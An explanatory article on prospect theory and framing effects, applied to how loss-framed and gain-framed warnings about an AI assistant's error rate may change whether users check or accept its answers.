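# Loss-Framed and Gain-Framed Warnings About AI Errors: How Wording Affects Users' Reliance

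## Gains, losses and reference points: the theory behind the two wordings

Framing is the choice among different descriptions of the same facts. A company whose AI assistant answers four questions in five correctly can tell users that 80% of the assistant's answers are correct or that 20% are wrong. It can also tell them what they gain by checking an answer, or what they may lose by not checking it. Psychologists have compared such wordings for decades, mostly in choices about money and medical treatment. They usually start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk.

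If every answer counts as either right or wrong, "80% correct" and "20% wrong" imply each other. A user deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how much work the check takes. Suppose a wrong answer leads to an hour of rework, and a check that catches every error takes ten minutes. Accepting answers unchecked then leads to an average of 12 minutes of rework per answer (20% of 60), so checking saves two minutes per answer, whichever wording the user has read. This reasoning follows a principle that decision theorists call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) write in *Advances in Prospect Theory* that the rational theory of choice assumes equivalent formulations of a problem give rise to the same order of preference.

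People regularly violate that principle. Prospect theory offers an explanation, but it supports opposite predictions about warnings of AI errors. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so reading about a system's errors might put users off it. People also often gamble when they face losses, so the same users might accept an answer without checking it.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, as when a nurse gives the dose that the system suggests or a programmer merges the code it wrote. Researchers measure reliance by behaviour, for instance by counting how often people change their own answer to match the system's. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. People may paste an answer from an assistant they distrust into a document because the deadline is an hour away, or check everything from one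 they rate highly out of habit. A drop in trust scores after a warning is therefore weak evidence that anyone acts differently.

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a user who accepts them all over-relies 20 times. Now suppose a warning makes this user reject 40 of the answers at random. On average, 8 of those will be wrong and 32 right, so over-reliance falls from 20 cases to 12 while under-reliance rises from 0 to 32. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

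### From expected utility to prospect theory

Before prospect theory, the standard account of choice under risk was expected utility theory. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. In economics, the outcomes are usually final states of wealth, so a person with $10,000 who may win $100 compares $10,000 with $10,100. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory instead assigns value to gains and losses, and it multiplies each value by a decision weight that differs from the probability.

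The 1979 paper splits a choice into two stages, editing and evaluation. In editing, a person simplifies the options by rounding figures, dropping parts that the options share and, above all, coding each outcome as a gain or a loss. In evaluation, the person puts a value on each edited option and chooses the best one. The later papers call the first stage framing.

Coding an outcome as a gain or a loss requires a reference point to compare it with. This is often the status quo, but it can also be an expectation or a target. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) give the example of someone who has lost $140 at the race track and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If the bettor counts from the present, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. If the bettor counts from the start of the day, it offers a chance to break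 even or to increase the loss from $140 to $150. The second way of counting makes the bet more attractive, and Tversky and Kahneman note that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

The theory describes how people evaluate outcomes much more exactly than how they frame them. Tversky and Kahneman concede in the 1992 paper that "no formal theory of framing is available". Once a person has a reference point, the formulas predict how they will judge an outcome, but not which reference point a given sentence will bring to mind. Someone who reads that an assistant is wrong 20% of the time may compare it with a flawless machine, last year's version or their own record. The error rate is a loss compared with the first and possibly a gain compared with the others.

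### The value function

Prospect theory describes the worth of a gain or loss with a value function, v. The 1992 paper uses a power form:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

To estimate the value function, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance to win $150 and a 75% chance to win $50, beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second series of more closely spaced amounts narrowed down the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure amount the student considered equal in value to the gamble. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β and 2.25 for λ.

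An exponent below 1 makes the curve flatten, so each further dollar counts slightly less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. Kahneman and Tversky call this diminishing sensitivity. It makes people more cautious about gains, because doubling a prize less than doubles its value, and more willing to take risks over losses, because doubling a loss less than doubles the pain.

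The other parameter, λ, stands for loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. A λ of 2.25 means that losing $100 hurts a little more than twice as much as winning $100 pleases. A more direct test in the same experiment produced a similar result. Students were offered an even chance of losing a fixed sum or winning a larger one, and the computer varied the prize until they would accept the bet. The median student wanted a possible gain of $101 to risk losing $50, $202 to risk losing $100, and $280 to risk losing $150.

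### The weighting function

Probability weighting is the tendency to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The 1992 paper models it with one formula and a separate parameter for gains and losses:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, and g is 0.61 for gains (the paper's γ) and 0.69 for losses (its δ). With g equal to 1 the formula would return the probability itself. With the estimated values it gives:

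| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

People give a 5% chance more than twice the weight its probability warrants, and a 95% chance clearly less than its probability warrants. The weighting curves cross the line of accurate weighting a little above one in three. They are fairly flat in the middle, so going from 50% to 80% adds 30 points of probability but only 19 points of weight for a gain. They are steep near the ends, which is why people pay a premium to turn "almost certain" into "certain".

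For a gamble with a single prize or a single loss x, the overall value is w(p) × v(x). Gambles with several outcomes need one more step, which was the main innovation of the 1992 version. The model ranks the outcomes, applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least $50, and then takes the differences between successive results to get each outcome's weight. Without that step, the original theory could predict that people would choose an option that was worse in every respect.

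Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. A stated probability is also easier to weigh than a vague one. Their 1992 paper cites evidence that people treat the same degree of uncertainty differently depending on its source, and often prefer to bet on events in a field they know well.

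### The disease problem and the reflection effect

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people. The second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option.

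A second group of 155 read the outcomes as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. The programmes were the same in both versions, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. This is risky-choice framing, which describes a sure option and a gamble either as gains or as losses. Researchers distinguish two other kinds of framing, and the sentence "80% of its answers are correct" belongs to one of those.

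Applying the 1992 estimates to the problem shows where the reversal comes from, though the calculation is only an illustration because the estimates describe money rather than lives. In the first version, saving 200 people has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. The chance of saving 600 has a value of 0.34 × 600^0.88, or about 94, so the sure option is better. In the second version, 400 certain deaths have a value of −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −438. The gamble has a value of 0.56 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88), or about −353, so it is less bad than the certain deaths.

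The curvature of the value function and the low weight on a two-thirds probability fully explain this result. Loss aversion does not affect it, because the factor 2.25 multiplies both options in the second version, and any other positive number would leave the ranking unchanged. Loss aversion matters when a single option mixes possible gains with possible losses, as an even bet does. Popular accounts often confuse it with the curvature and explain the disease problem by saying that people hate losses. The difference matters for predicting the effect of a warning, because loss aversion makes people turn down a bet that could end in a gain or a loss, while the curvature makes them take a bet when every option looks like a loss.

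With money, too, risk preference reverses when losses replace gains of the same size, which is called the reflection effect. In the 1981 paper, 84% of 150 respondents preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. Of the same people, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The gains and losses in these two choices don't match exactly, but some in the 1992 experiment do. The median student in that experiment valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, well under the average payoff of $50. The student considered an even chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42, and so would have gambled rather than pay $45 to avoid it.

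Such preferences can cost money. In the 1981 experiment, 73% of respondents combined the sure $240 with the gamble on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. People missed this because they framed the two decisions separately. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined versions to another 86 people, all of them picked the better one.

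### The fourfold pattern

"Losses make people gamble" is a fair summary of the disease problem and only half of the theory. The disease problem has a large probability of loss, two in three. With small probabilities the preferences turn round, as the median cash equivalents from the 1992 experiment show:

| | Gain of $100 | Loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance (average $5) | As good as a sure $14: risk seeking | As bad as losing a sure $8: risk averse |
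| 95% chance (average $95) | As good as a sure $78: risk averse | As bad as losing a sure $84: risk seeking |

The right-hand column is the one relevant to warnings. The median student would have paid up to $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, although the average loss was only $5, much as people do when they buy insurance. To avoid a 95% chance of the same loss, the student would have paid no more than $84 and would have gambled rather than pay more, although the average loss was $95.

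Diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting together produce the pattern. Diminishing sensitivity always favours risk when people face losses, but the effect of probability weighting depends on how likely the loss is. People give too little weight to a likely loss, which makes them more willing to take risks, and too much weight to an unlikely one, which makes them less willing. At 5%, the extra weight has a larger effect than diminishing sensitivity, so people become cautious.

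The pattern held for individuals as well as for medians. All 25 students were mostly risk averse for gains with a probability of 50% or more, and mostly risk seeking for losses in that range. Twenty-two of them showed all four parts of the pattern. Across all students' choices, they took the risk in 87% of cases when the loss was likely and in 20% when its probability was 10% or less. But a student's behavior in one part of the pattern predicted little about their behavior in another. The correlations between risk taking for gains and for losses of the opposite likelihood averaged about 0.05, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk taking.

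The switch from caution to gambling comes somewhere between those ranges. For a 10% chance of losing $200, the median cash equivalent was −$23, slightly worse than the average loss of $20 and so still cautious. For a 25% chance of losing $100, it was −$23.50 against an average loss of $25, which is close to neutral. At a risk of 20%, like the one in the opening example, the theory predicts hardly any preference for caution or gambling. DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, report that the framing effect itself follows an inverted U, strongest in the middle of the probability range and weaker towards both ends.

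People also overweighted small chances when large sums were at stake. The students of 1992 received a flat $25 whatever they chose, so their answers might have been careless. To address this concern, the paper cites a study in Beijing by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, whose participants could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. They still priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payoff. But they showed little of the expected caution when a win was likely, so the study supports the overall pattern less strongly than the California sample does.

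### How well the findings have replicated

The 1979 experiments were small by present standards, with 64 to 141 people per question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 original choices with 4,098 participants in 19 countries and 13 languages, updating only the currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the items, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between items matched the theory's predictions. Most effects were smaller than in 1979.

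For loss framing, the results on the reflection effect matter more than the overall replication result, because they were the weakest. Ten of the 13 comparisons replicated in every country, and the other three all tested reflection. Those three replicated in 84%, 63% and 16% of the countries. In the 16% case, participants were close to indifferent in both the gain and loss versions, so there was no preference to reverse, and Ruggeri and colleagues do not count it as evidence against the effect. Even so, the evidence that losses reverse people's attitude to risk is weaker than the evidence for the rest of prospect theory.

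That study did not include the disease problem, which has been tested separately. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Three of the four used problems tailored to the participants' own line of work. In all four, people took more risk when the problem was worded in terms of losses. Professional experience evidently does not remove the effect, at least in hypothetical problems.

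Replication doesn't establish what causes the effect, and the most discussed objection is linguistic. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". If so, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, and it is sensible to choose it more often there. Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

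The gap shrank from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group the change was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the procedure after reading the paper before its formal publication. With about 98 people per group, they found a strong framing effect even when the wording included "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In two recent classes totaling 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 lives for certain and 25% chose to let 400 people die. Mandel disputed parts of the replication in a reply.

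Another answer comes from the 1979 paper itself, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 in cash, and to choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another group imagined having received 2,000, and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same final sums: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% chose the certain option, and in the second 69% chose the gamble. Hardly anyone reads a payment of 500 as "at least 500", so the "at least" reading cannot explain this reversal.

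A related but better-supported objection is that the description of the sure option in the disease problem gives only half of its outcome, the 200 saved or the 400 dead, while the description of the gamble gives both good and bad outcomes. In 1995 Anton Kühberger completed the description of the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved") and the framing effect disappeared. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 18 ways of describing the options on 906 people online and 521 students. Whether a description mentioned good outcomes, bad ones or both explained much of the variation in people's choices, which prospect theory does not predict, but a considerable framing effect remained.

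The framing effect remained even where the descriptions were complete, which contradicted Kühberger's result, but this finding rested on only 97 people. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, therefore repeated the experiment with a sample of 1,697 people matched to US census data. The effect persisted among the 477 who received fully described options. People answering the disease problem thus seem to respond both to gains and losses, as prospect theory describes, and to whichever half of the outcome the text mentions. The second response matters for a one-line warning, which usually has room for only one half. McKenzie and colleagues also note that framing effects on risk preferences change when a problem gives percentages of lives saved instead of numbers of lives.

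### Is it a mistake to respond to the wording?

Kahneman and Tversky regarded framing effects as failures of rationality, comparable to optical illusions. McKenzie and colleagues disagree, partly because description invariance assumes that a rational person always has a definite ranking of the options, which many people don't. Someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 breaks no rule by buying it for $15 one day and declining it at that price the next. If a person ranks neither option above the other, a choice that follows the wording is arbitrary but not wrong.

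Two logically equivalent sentences can carry different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. Psychologists call this information leakage. For example, people tend to call a glass "half empty" when it used to be full. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants describing a research team were more likely to report its number of successes if the team was strong than if it was weak. A listener who hears about failures can reasonably infer that the speaker is unimpressed, or that the failure rate is higher than usual.

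The argument works well for a single figure, such as a survival rate or an accuracy rate. A reader who thinks less of an assistant after seeing "20% of its answers are wrong" may therefore be drawing a fair inference about whoever wrote the sentence. The argument works less well for the disease problem, where both options come in the same frame. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown how that frame could leak information in favour of one of them. So far, then, the argument doesn't justify preferring the gamble when the sure option is worded as 400 deaths, though the first defence may still apply.

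McKenzie and colleagues also asked ordinary people whether a doctor's wording should influence a patient's decision. Participants read about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% of them sick, and saw a pie chart showing that the two descriptions were equivalent. Some then read an argument that the wording should make no difference, others read an argument that it gives the patient information, and the rest read both arguments or neither. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the wording influence the decision, and the arguments made no significant difference to that view.

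## Identifying which kind of framing a warning uses

Psychologists use "framing" for the wording of a single description, such as a doctor's statement that a treatment cures 80% of patients, and for the wording of a choice between two options, as in the disease problem. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) divided framing studies into three kinds to explain why their results seemed to conflict: risky-choice, attribute and goal framing. The kinds differ in what the researcher varies and measures, and negative wording usually has a different effect in each.

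### The three kinds

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing. In studies of this kind, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, usually with the same average outcome. Researchers word both options as either gains or losses and count how many people choose the gamble. More people gamble when the options are worded as losses, which is usually explained by prospect theory.

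Attribute framing describes one property of a thing either by the share that is good or by the share that is bad. People usually rate the thing higher when they read the positive wording. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of ground beef, which people rated higher when it was described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". A common explanation is that positive words call up positive associations.

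A goal-framed message urges people to do something, such as wear a seat belt, by naming either the advantage of doing it or the disadvantage of not doing it. Both versions promote the same action, and researchers measure whether people take it or intend to. According to *Framing Effects*, people most often respond better to the version that names the disadvantage, although results for health messages are mixed. The usual explanation for the better response is loss aversion.

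The same AI assistant can carry warnings of all three kinds. Suppose 80% of its answers are correct, and a user asks it for a formula to convert 100 customer records before a deadline. A wrong formula would ruin every record. The user could convert 80 records by hand in time.

| Kind | Positive or gain wording | Negative or loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 80% of this assistant's answers are correct. | 20% of this assistant's answers are incorrect. |
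| Goal | Check the formula before you use it. If you check, you gain a chance to catch an error. | Check the formula before you use it. If you don't check, you lose a chance to catch an error. |
| Risky choice | If you work by hand, 80 records will be ready on time. If you use the formula unchecked, there is an 80% chance that all 100 will be ready and a 20% chance that none will. | If you work by hand, 20 records will be late. If you use the formula unchecked, there is an 80% chance that none will be late and a 20% chance that all 100 will. |

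The attribute pair has an accuracy frame and an error frame. In the risky-choice pair, both options deliver 80 records on average. Only the goal pair has a gain-framed and a loss-framed warning in the strict sense.

### Sorting a real notice

The type of framing depends on whether each sentence in a notice describes the system, urges an action, or sets a sure option against a gamble. OpenAI has displayed this line under ChatGPT's text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The first sentence describes the system but gives no figure, so it has no equivalent positive version. "ChatGPT can give correct answers" is a different claim. The second sentence urges an action without naming what the user would gain or lose, so it isn't a goal frame either. The line is a general error notice, and experiments that compare two equivalent wordings don't directly apply to it.

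Other notices mix two kinds of framing. "One answer in five is wrong, so check it or you may lose an hour's work" combines an error frame with a loss-framed warning. If a company tests this against "four answers in five are correct" and finds that users check more, it won't know which part of the notice caused the increase.

The kind of framing depends on what the writer varies, not on the effect the writer hopes for. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer had 468 people choose among three AI systems, the most accurate of which was also the hardest to understand. Some participants saw accuracy rates and others saw error rates. The researchers expected an attribute framing effect on people's opinion of the system. They also expected a goal framing effect, because reading about errors might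 make avoiding them people's main aim and push them towards the most accurate system.

However, neither version urged people to do anything, so both were attribute frames by the definitions above. The wording affected how competent people thought their chosen system was, but did not significantly affect which system they chose.

### Why the kind matters

Describing a system by its error rate usually lowers people's opinion of it, and a loss-framed warning usually makes them more willing to do what it urges. Both effects encourage users to check the output. But in a risky choice, loss wording makes people more willing to gamble, which here means using the output unchecked. Citing the disease problem to predict how users will react to "20% of its answers are incorrect" therefore applies a result about risky choices to an attribute frame.

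Most experiments on AI warnings use attribute frames. Participants read an accuracy or error rate and then rate the system or decide whether to follow its advice. They do not choose between a sure loss and a gamble, so these experiments do not test prospect theory's reversal of risk preference, and a lower opinion of the system after reading its error rate is not evidence against it.

Real users face something like a gamble, such as the choice between ten minutes of checking and a 20% chance of an hour's rework. But a warning that gives only an error rate leaves out both times, so users have to frame the choice for themselves. Some will see the ten minutes as a sure loss and others as part of the job. To test the reversal, a researcher would need to spell out both options or ask users how they see the options.

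### Associations or information?

Two rival explanations of attribute framing make different predictions about warnings. Levin and colleagues trace framing effects to valence-based encoding, in which people register information as positive or negative when they take it in. For example, "lean" has good associations and "fat" has bad ones. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) adds evidence that attention also plays a part, without ruling out associations. On the association account, readers react to the words themselves, so it shouldn't matter who chose a warning's wording or why.

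The other explanation is information leakage: readers infer something from the speaker's choice of frame. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent if nobody can draw a choice-relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. To see when a frame does carry information, let C be some fact about the system, such as an unusually high error rate, and let A and B be the two frames. If speakers are more likely to choose A when C is true, then hearing A makes C more probable than hearing B does:

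if P(A | C) > P(A | not C), then P(C | A) > P(C | B)

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. Participants tended to frame the result in terms of the colour that had come up more often than expected.

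Listeners respond to this. In another of the experiments, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup". A questionnaire showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the task.

These experiments don't show that such inferences cause framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Lim Leong and others that tested this with a basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player's value and showed the usual framing effect. A second group read one of the two wordings and estimated how often a typical player scores. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group read the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, together with an estimate from someone in the second group. This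 group's ratings showed a similar effect even though the player's record wasn't framed, so the inference alone was enough to produce it.

Leong's team also found a much smaller framing effect among people who knew basketball well, who presumably had less need to guess what was normal. The same people were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment. This difference is hard to explain by associations alone, unless knowing a subject also weakens the associations of its words.

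Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found a related pattern in sentences without numbers. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" implies that boys set the standard. People who were better at noticing such implications were more likely to conclude that the group mentioned second was naturally more skilled.

Other results fit the association account better. In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, Leong (2020) told some of 439 students that a computer had chosen the basketball wording at random. Students can learn nothing about the player from a random choice, yet the framing effect was about as large as when a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording. In two further experiments, it made no difference whether a torn beef label had limited the speaker's choice of words. Leong suspects that the inference is fast and largely unconscious,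 so people can't stop making it even when they know the wording is uninformative. That may be right, but the association account predicts the same results without this assumption.

In Leong's last experiment, a game for pairs, listeners stopped responding to frames when the speaker gained from misleading them. The speaker saw two cups of water and described one by how full or how empty it was. The listener then guessed whether it was fuller or emptier than the other, hidden cup. When both players scored for a correct guess, listeners guessed "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" description and 33% of the time after an "empty" one. When the speaker scored for wrong guesses instead, the figures were 51% and 50%.

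The result is limited as evidence about warnings. The pairs always played the cooperative rounds first, and they learned after each round whether the guess was right, feedback that readers of a warning rarely get. Some listeners may also have matched "full" with "fuller". In a follow-up, Leong asked whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier, and the pairs were just as likely to settle on the opposite code.

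### When a vendor volunteers its error rate

Van Buiten and Keren (2009) found in *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* that people who recommend an option they prefer mostly describe it in positive terms. Buyers therefore have reason to expect "80% correct" from a vendor. If the vendor writes "20% incorrect" instead, the association account predicts that buyers will think less of the product, just as they would if a regulator or a competitor had written it.

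Under information leakage, the prediction depends on why readers think the vendor chose that wording. Suppose a buyer believes that half of all vendors sell assistants with a higher error rate than usual, and that 15% of those vendors state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate, compared with 5% of the others. After reading an error rate, the buyer should put the chance of a worse-than-usual assistant at 75% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05)). After reading an accuracy rate, the chance is 47%, close to the original 50%. The error rate is more informative because vendors state it less often. McKenzie and colleagues report the same asymmetry for glasses of water. People usually say how full a glass is, so listeners infer more from "half empty" than from "half full".

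A buyer who believes that only confident vendors publish their errors would reverse the percentages, lowering the estimated chance of a worse-than-usual assistant to 25%. If the law required every vendor to state an error rate, the wording would carry no information about the product. Information leakage can therefore explain a worse opinion, a better one or no change, so the theory is hard to refute unless researchers also measure what readers infer.

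A clearer test is to add the normal error rate to the notice, for example by stating that comparable assistants get 30% of answers wrong. Readers can then infer less from the choice between "80% correct" and "20% incorrect", so information leakage predicts a smaller framing effect, while the association account gives no reason to expect one. The basketball experts' answers support information leakage on this point.

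If frames carry information, responding to them can be rational, and many people stand by their response. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate ground beef labelled "85% lean" and "15% fat", and 45% rated the two differently. They then showed participants both descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15% of participants changed an answer.

But the reliability of the inference depends on how well the reader understands how vendors choose their words. If nearly every vendor advertises accuracy, a buyer is wrong to take "80% correct" as a sign of an unusually good product.

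### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

Before comparing two wordings, a writer should make sure they differ only in their frame. For accuracy and error frames, four checks catch most problems.

1. Both figures must describe the same quantity. If an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, answers 12% wrongly and declines the rest, "20% of its answers are wrong" is false. A completed description also needs a completed counterpart, because risky-choice experiments have shown that mentioning only one half of an outcome affects people's choices.
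2. Both figures need the same denominator. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, then 67% of conversations with five answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.8⁵). "80% of answers are correct" and "67% of conversations contain an error" may both be true, but they are not two frames of one figure. It also helps to keep the format the same, for instance "80 out of 100" and "20 out of 100".
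3. The scope must match. Both figures should come from the same version of the system, doing the same tasks over the same period. "80% correct on tax questions" has no counterpart in "20% incorrect".
4. Length and prominence should match too. Hunsicker and colleagues kept their descriptions as parallel as possible in word count and density of information. In a product, the writer also has to match position, type size and colour, and avoid pairing a mild word such as "correct" with a strong one such as "fabricated".

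Goal frames need an extra check because the gain and loss versions don't imply each other. For example, "If you check, you can catch an error" leaves open what happens if you don't check. Both versions should name the same action and the same consequence, and make that consequence sound equally likely.

Two wordings can pass all these checks and still lead readers to different conclusions about the system. To test for this, the writer can show each version to a separate group and ask what share of answers a typical assistant gets wrong. If readers of the error frame give a lower figure than the other group, they have taken the wording as a sign that this assistant is worse than most.

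## Predicting whether a warning raises or lowers reliance

After reading a warning about AI errors, a user still has to choose whether to accept the next answer, check it or do the work by hand. Prospect theory can assign a value to each option. Which option has the highest value depends on the reference point from which the user measures gains and losses, and on which option seems to be the risky one.

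### Accept or check

Suppose an assistant drafts a budget table that has a 20% chance of containing an error. An uncaught error takes the user 50 minutes to repair. Checking the table takes 10 minutes and finds and fixes any error. Checking and not checking both take 10 minutes on average, so someone who cared only about average time would have no preference. Any preference in the model comes from the reference point and from how people value outcomes and weigh probabilities. The calculations below use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, which describe students' choices about money. For choices about time, they are therefore more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

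A user who expects a correct answer without spending any time on it counts every minute as a loss. Checking is then a sure loss of 10 minutes, with a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or −17.1. Accepting the draft carries a 20% chance of losing 50 minutes. The weight for that probability is 0.257, so accepting has a value of 0.257 × (−2.25 × 50^0.88), or −18.1, slightly worse than checking.

Another user starts from the worst case, losing 50 minutes on a draft, and counts each minute below 50 as a gain. Checking the draft saves 40 minutes for certain, which has a value of 40^0.88, or 25.7. Accepting it gives an 80% chance of saving 50 minutes, which has a value of 0.607 × 50^0.88, or 19.0, so checking is clearly the better option for this user.

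Values from different reference points are hard to compare, but the longest check that each user would be willing to make is not. Let L be the cost of a missed error and p the chance of one, and let w⁻ and w⁺ be the weighting functions for losses and gains. Setting the values of the two options equal gives the longest acceptable check, c:

counting losses: c = L × w⁻(p)^(1/0.88)

counting gains: c = L × [1 − w⁺(1 − p)^(1/0.88)]

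The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 cancels out of the first formula. With L at 50 minutes, the formulas give:

| Chance of an error | Average loss from accepting | Longest check, counting losses | Longest check, counting gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 min | 4.1 min | 11.6 min |
| 20% | 10 min | 10.7 min | 21.6 min |
| 50% | 25 min | 20.4 min | 31.3 min |

Counting losses makes unchecked acceptance relatively more attractive in every row. At a 20% error rate, it halves the length of the longest check a user will do, though the user will still barely accept a ten-minute check. When the error rate is 50% and a check takes 25 minutes, a user who counts losses accepts without checking, valuing acceptance at −31.9 and checking at −38.2, while a user who counts gains checks, valuing acceptance at 13.2 and checking at 17.0.

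If checking always takes as much time as the user would lose on average by not checking, the user who counts losses stops checking and gambles once the error rate reaches just under 25%. Below that rate, this user overweights the small chance of an error and so stays cautious. A loss frame is therefore least likely to backfire when the system is rarely wrong. It is riskier when the system is wrong a third or half of the time, which is also when users have the most errors to catch.

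### When the wording also changes the apparent error rate

The model so far holds the chance of an error fixed, but readers may take "20% of its answers are wrong" as a sign that the assistant is worse than usual. That inference makes checking more attractive, while thinking in terms of losses makes it less attractive. The formulas let us compare the two effects.

A user may already count every minute as a loss. If the wording makes this user act as though the error rate were 25% instead of 20%, the longest check they will accept rises from 10.7 to 12.4 minutes. The warning reduces unchecked acceptance, and no shift in the user's reference point counteracts this effect.

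If a warning moves a user all the way from counting gains to counting losses, they become less willing to check. A user who would have spent up to 21.6 minutes on a check before reading it would stay equally willing only if the warning also made them act as though the error rate were about 54%. Few warnings could raise the apparent error rate that far or move someone's reference point from the worst case to the best one. A bare error rate mentions neither repair time nor checking time, so it seems more likely to change the apparent error rate than how users count their time. A warning that spells out both times as losses is more likely to make users gamble on skipping the check.

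### Counting from the work done by hand

Users who could do the task themselves may compare using the AI with working by hand. Suppose the budget table takes 20 minutes by hand. Accepting the draft has an 80% chance of saving 20 minutes and a 20% chance of losing 30, because repairs would take 50 minutes instead of the 20 needed by hand. The possible gain contributes 0.607 × 20^0.88, or 8.5, and the possible loss contributes 0.257 × (−2.25 × 30^0.88), or −11.5. The total is about −3, compared with zero for working by hand.

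A ten-minute check saves ten minutes for certain and has a value of 7.6, so a user who can check will. When the only way to check is to redo the work, the user has to choose between accepting the AI's output and working by hand. The model predicts that they will reject the output, even though accepting it would save ten minutes on average.

This result depends on loss aversion. Without it, the possible loss would count for only −5.1 and accepting would have a value of 3.4. The user accepts the draft only if the loss-aversion factor is below about 1.65. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 607 estimates that puts the average between 1.8 and 2.1, so the prediction holds even without the rather high figure of 2.25. It would change with a lower error rate. At 10%, accepting has a value of 2.3 and the user takes the draft.

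The two conflicting predictions about loss-framed warnings therefore apply in different situations. Users who see only losses are more willing to risk using an unchecked answer, while those who compare the AI with working by hand are more willing to reject it. New users are more likely to make that comparison than people who have used the assistant for months, who may take effortless answers for granted.

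### When the AI is the safe option

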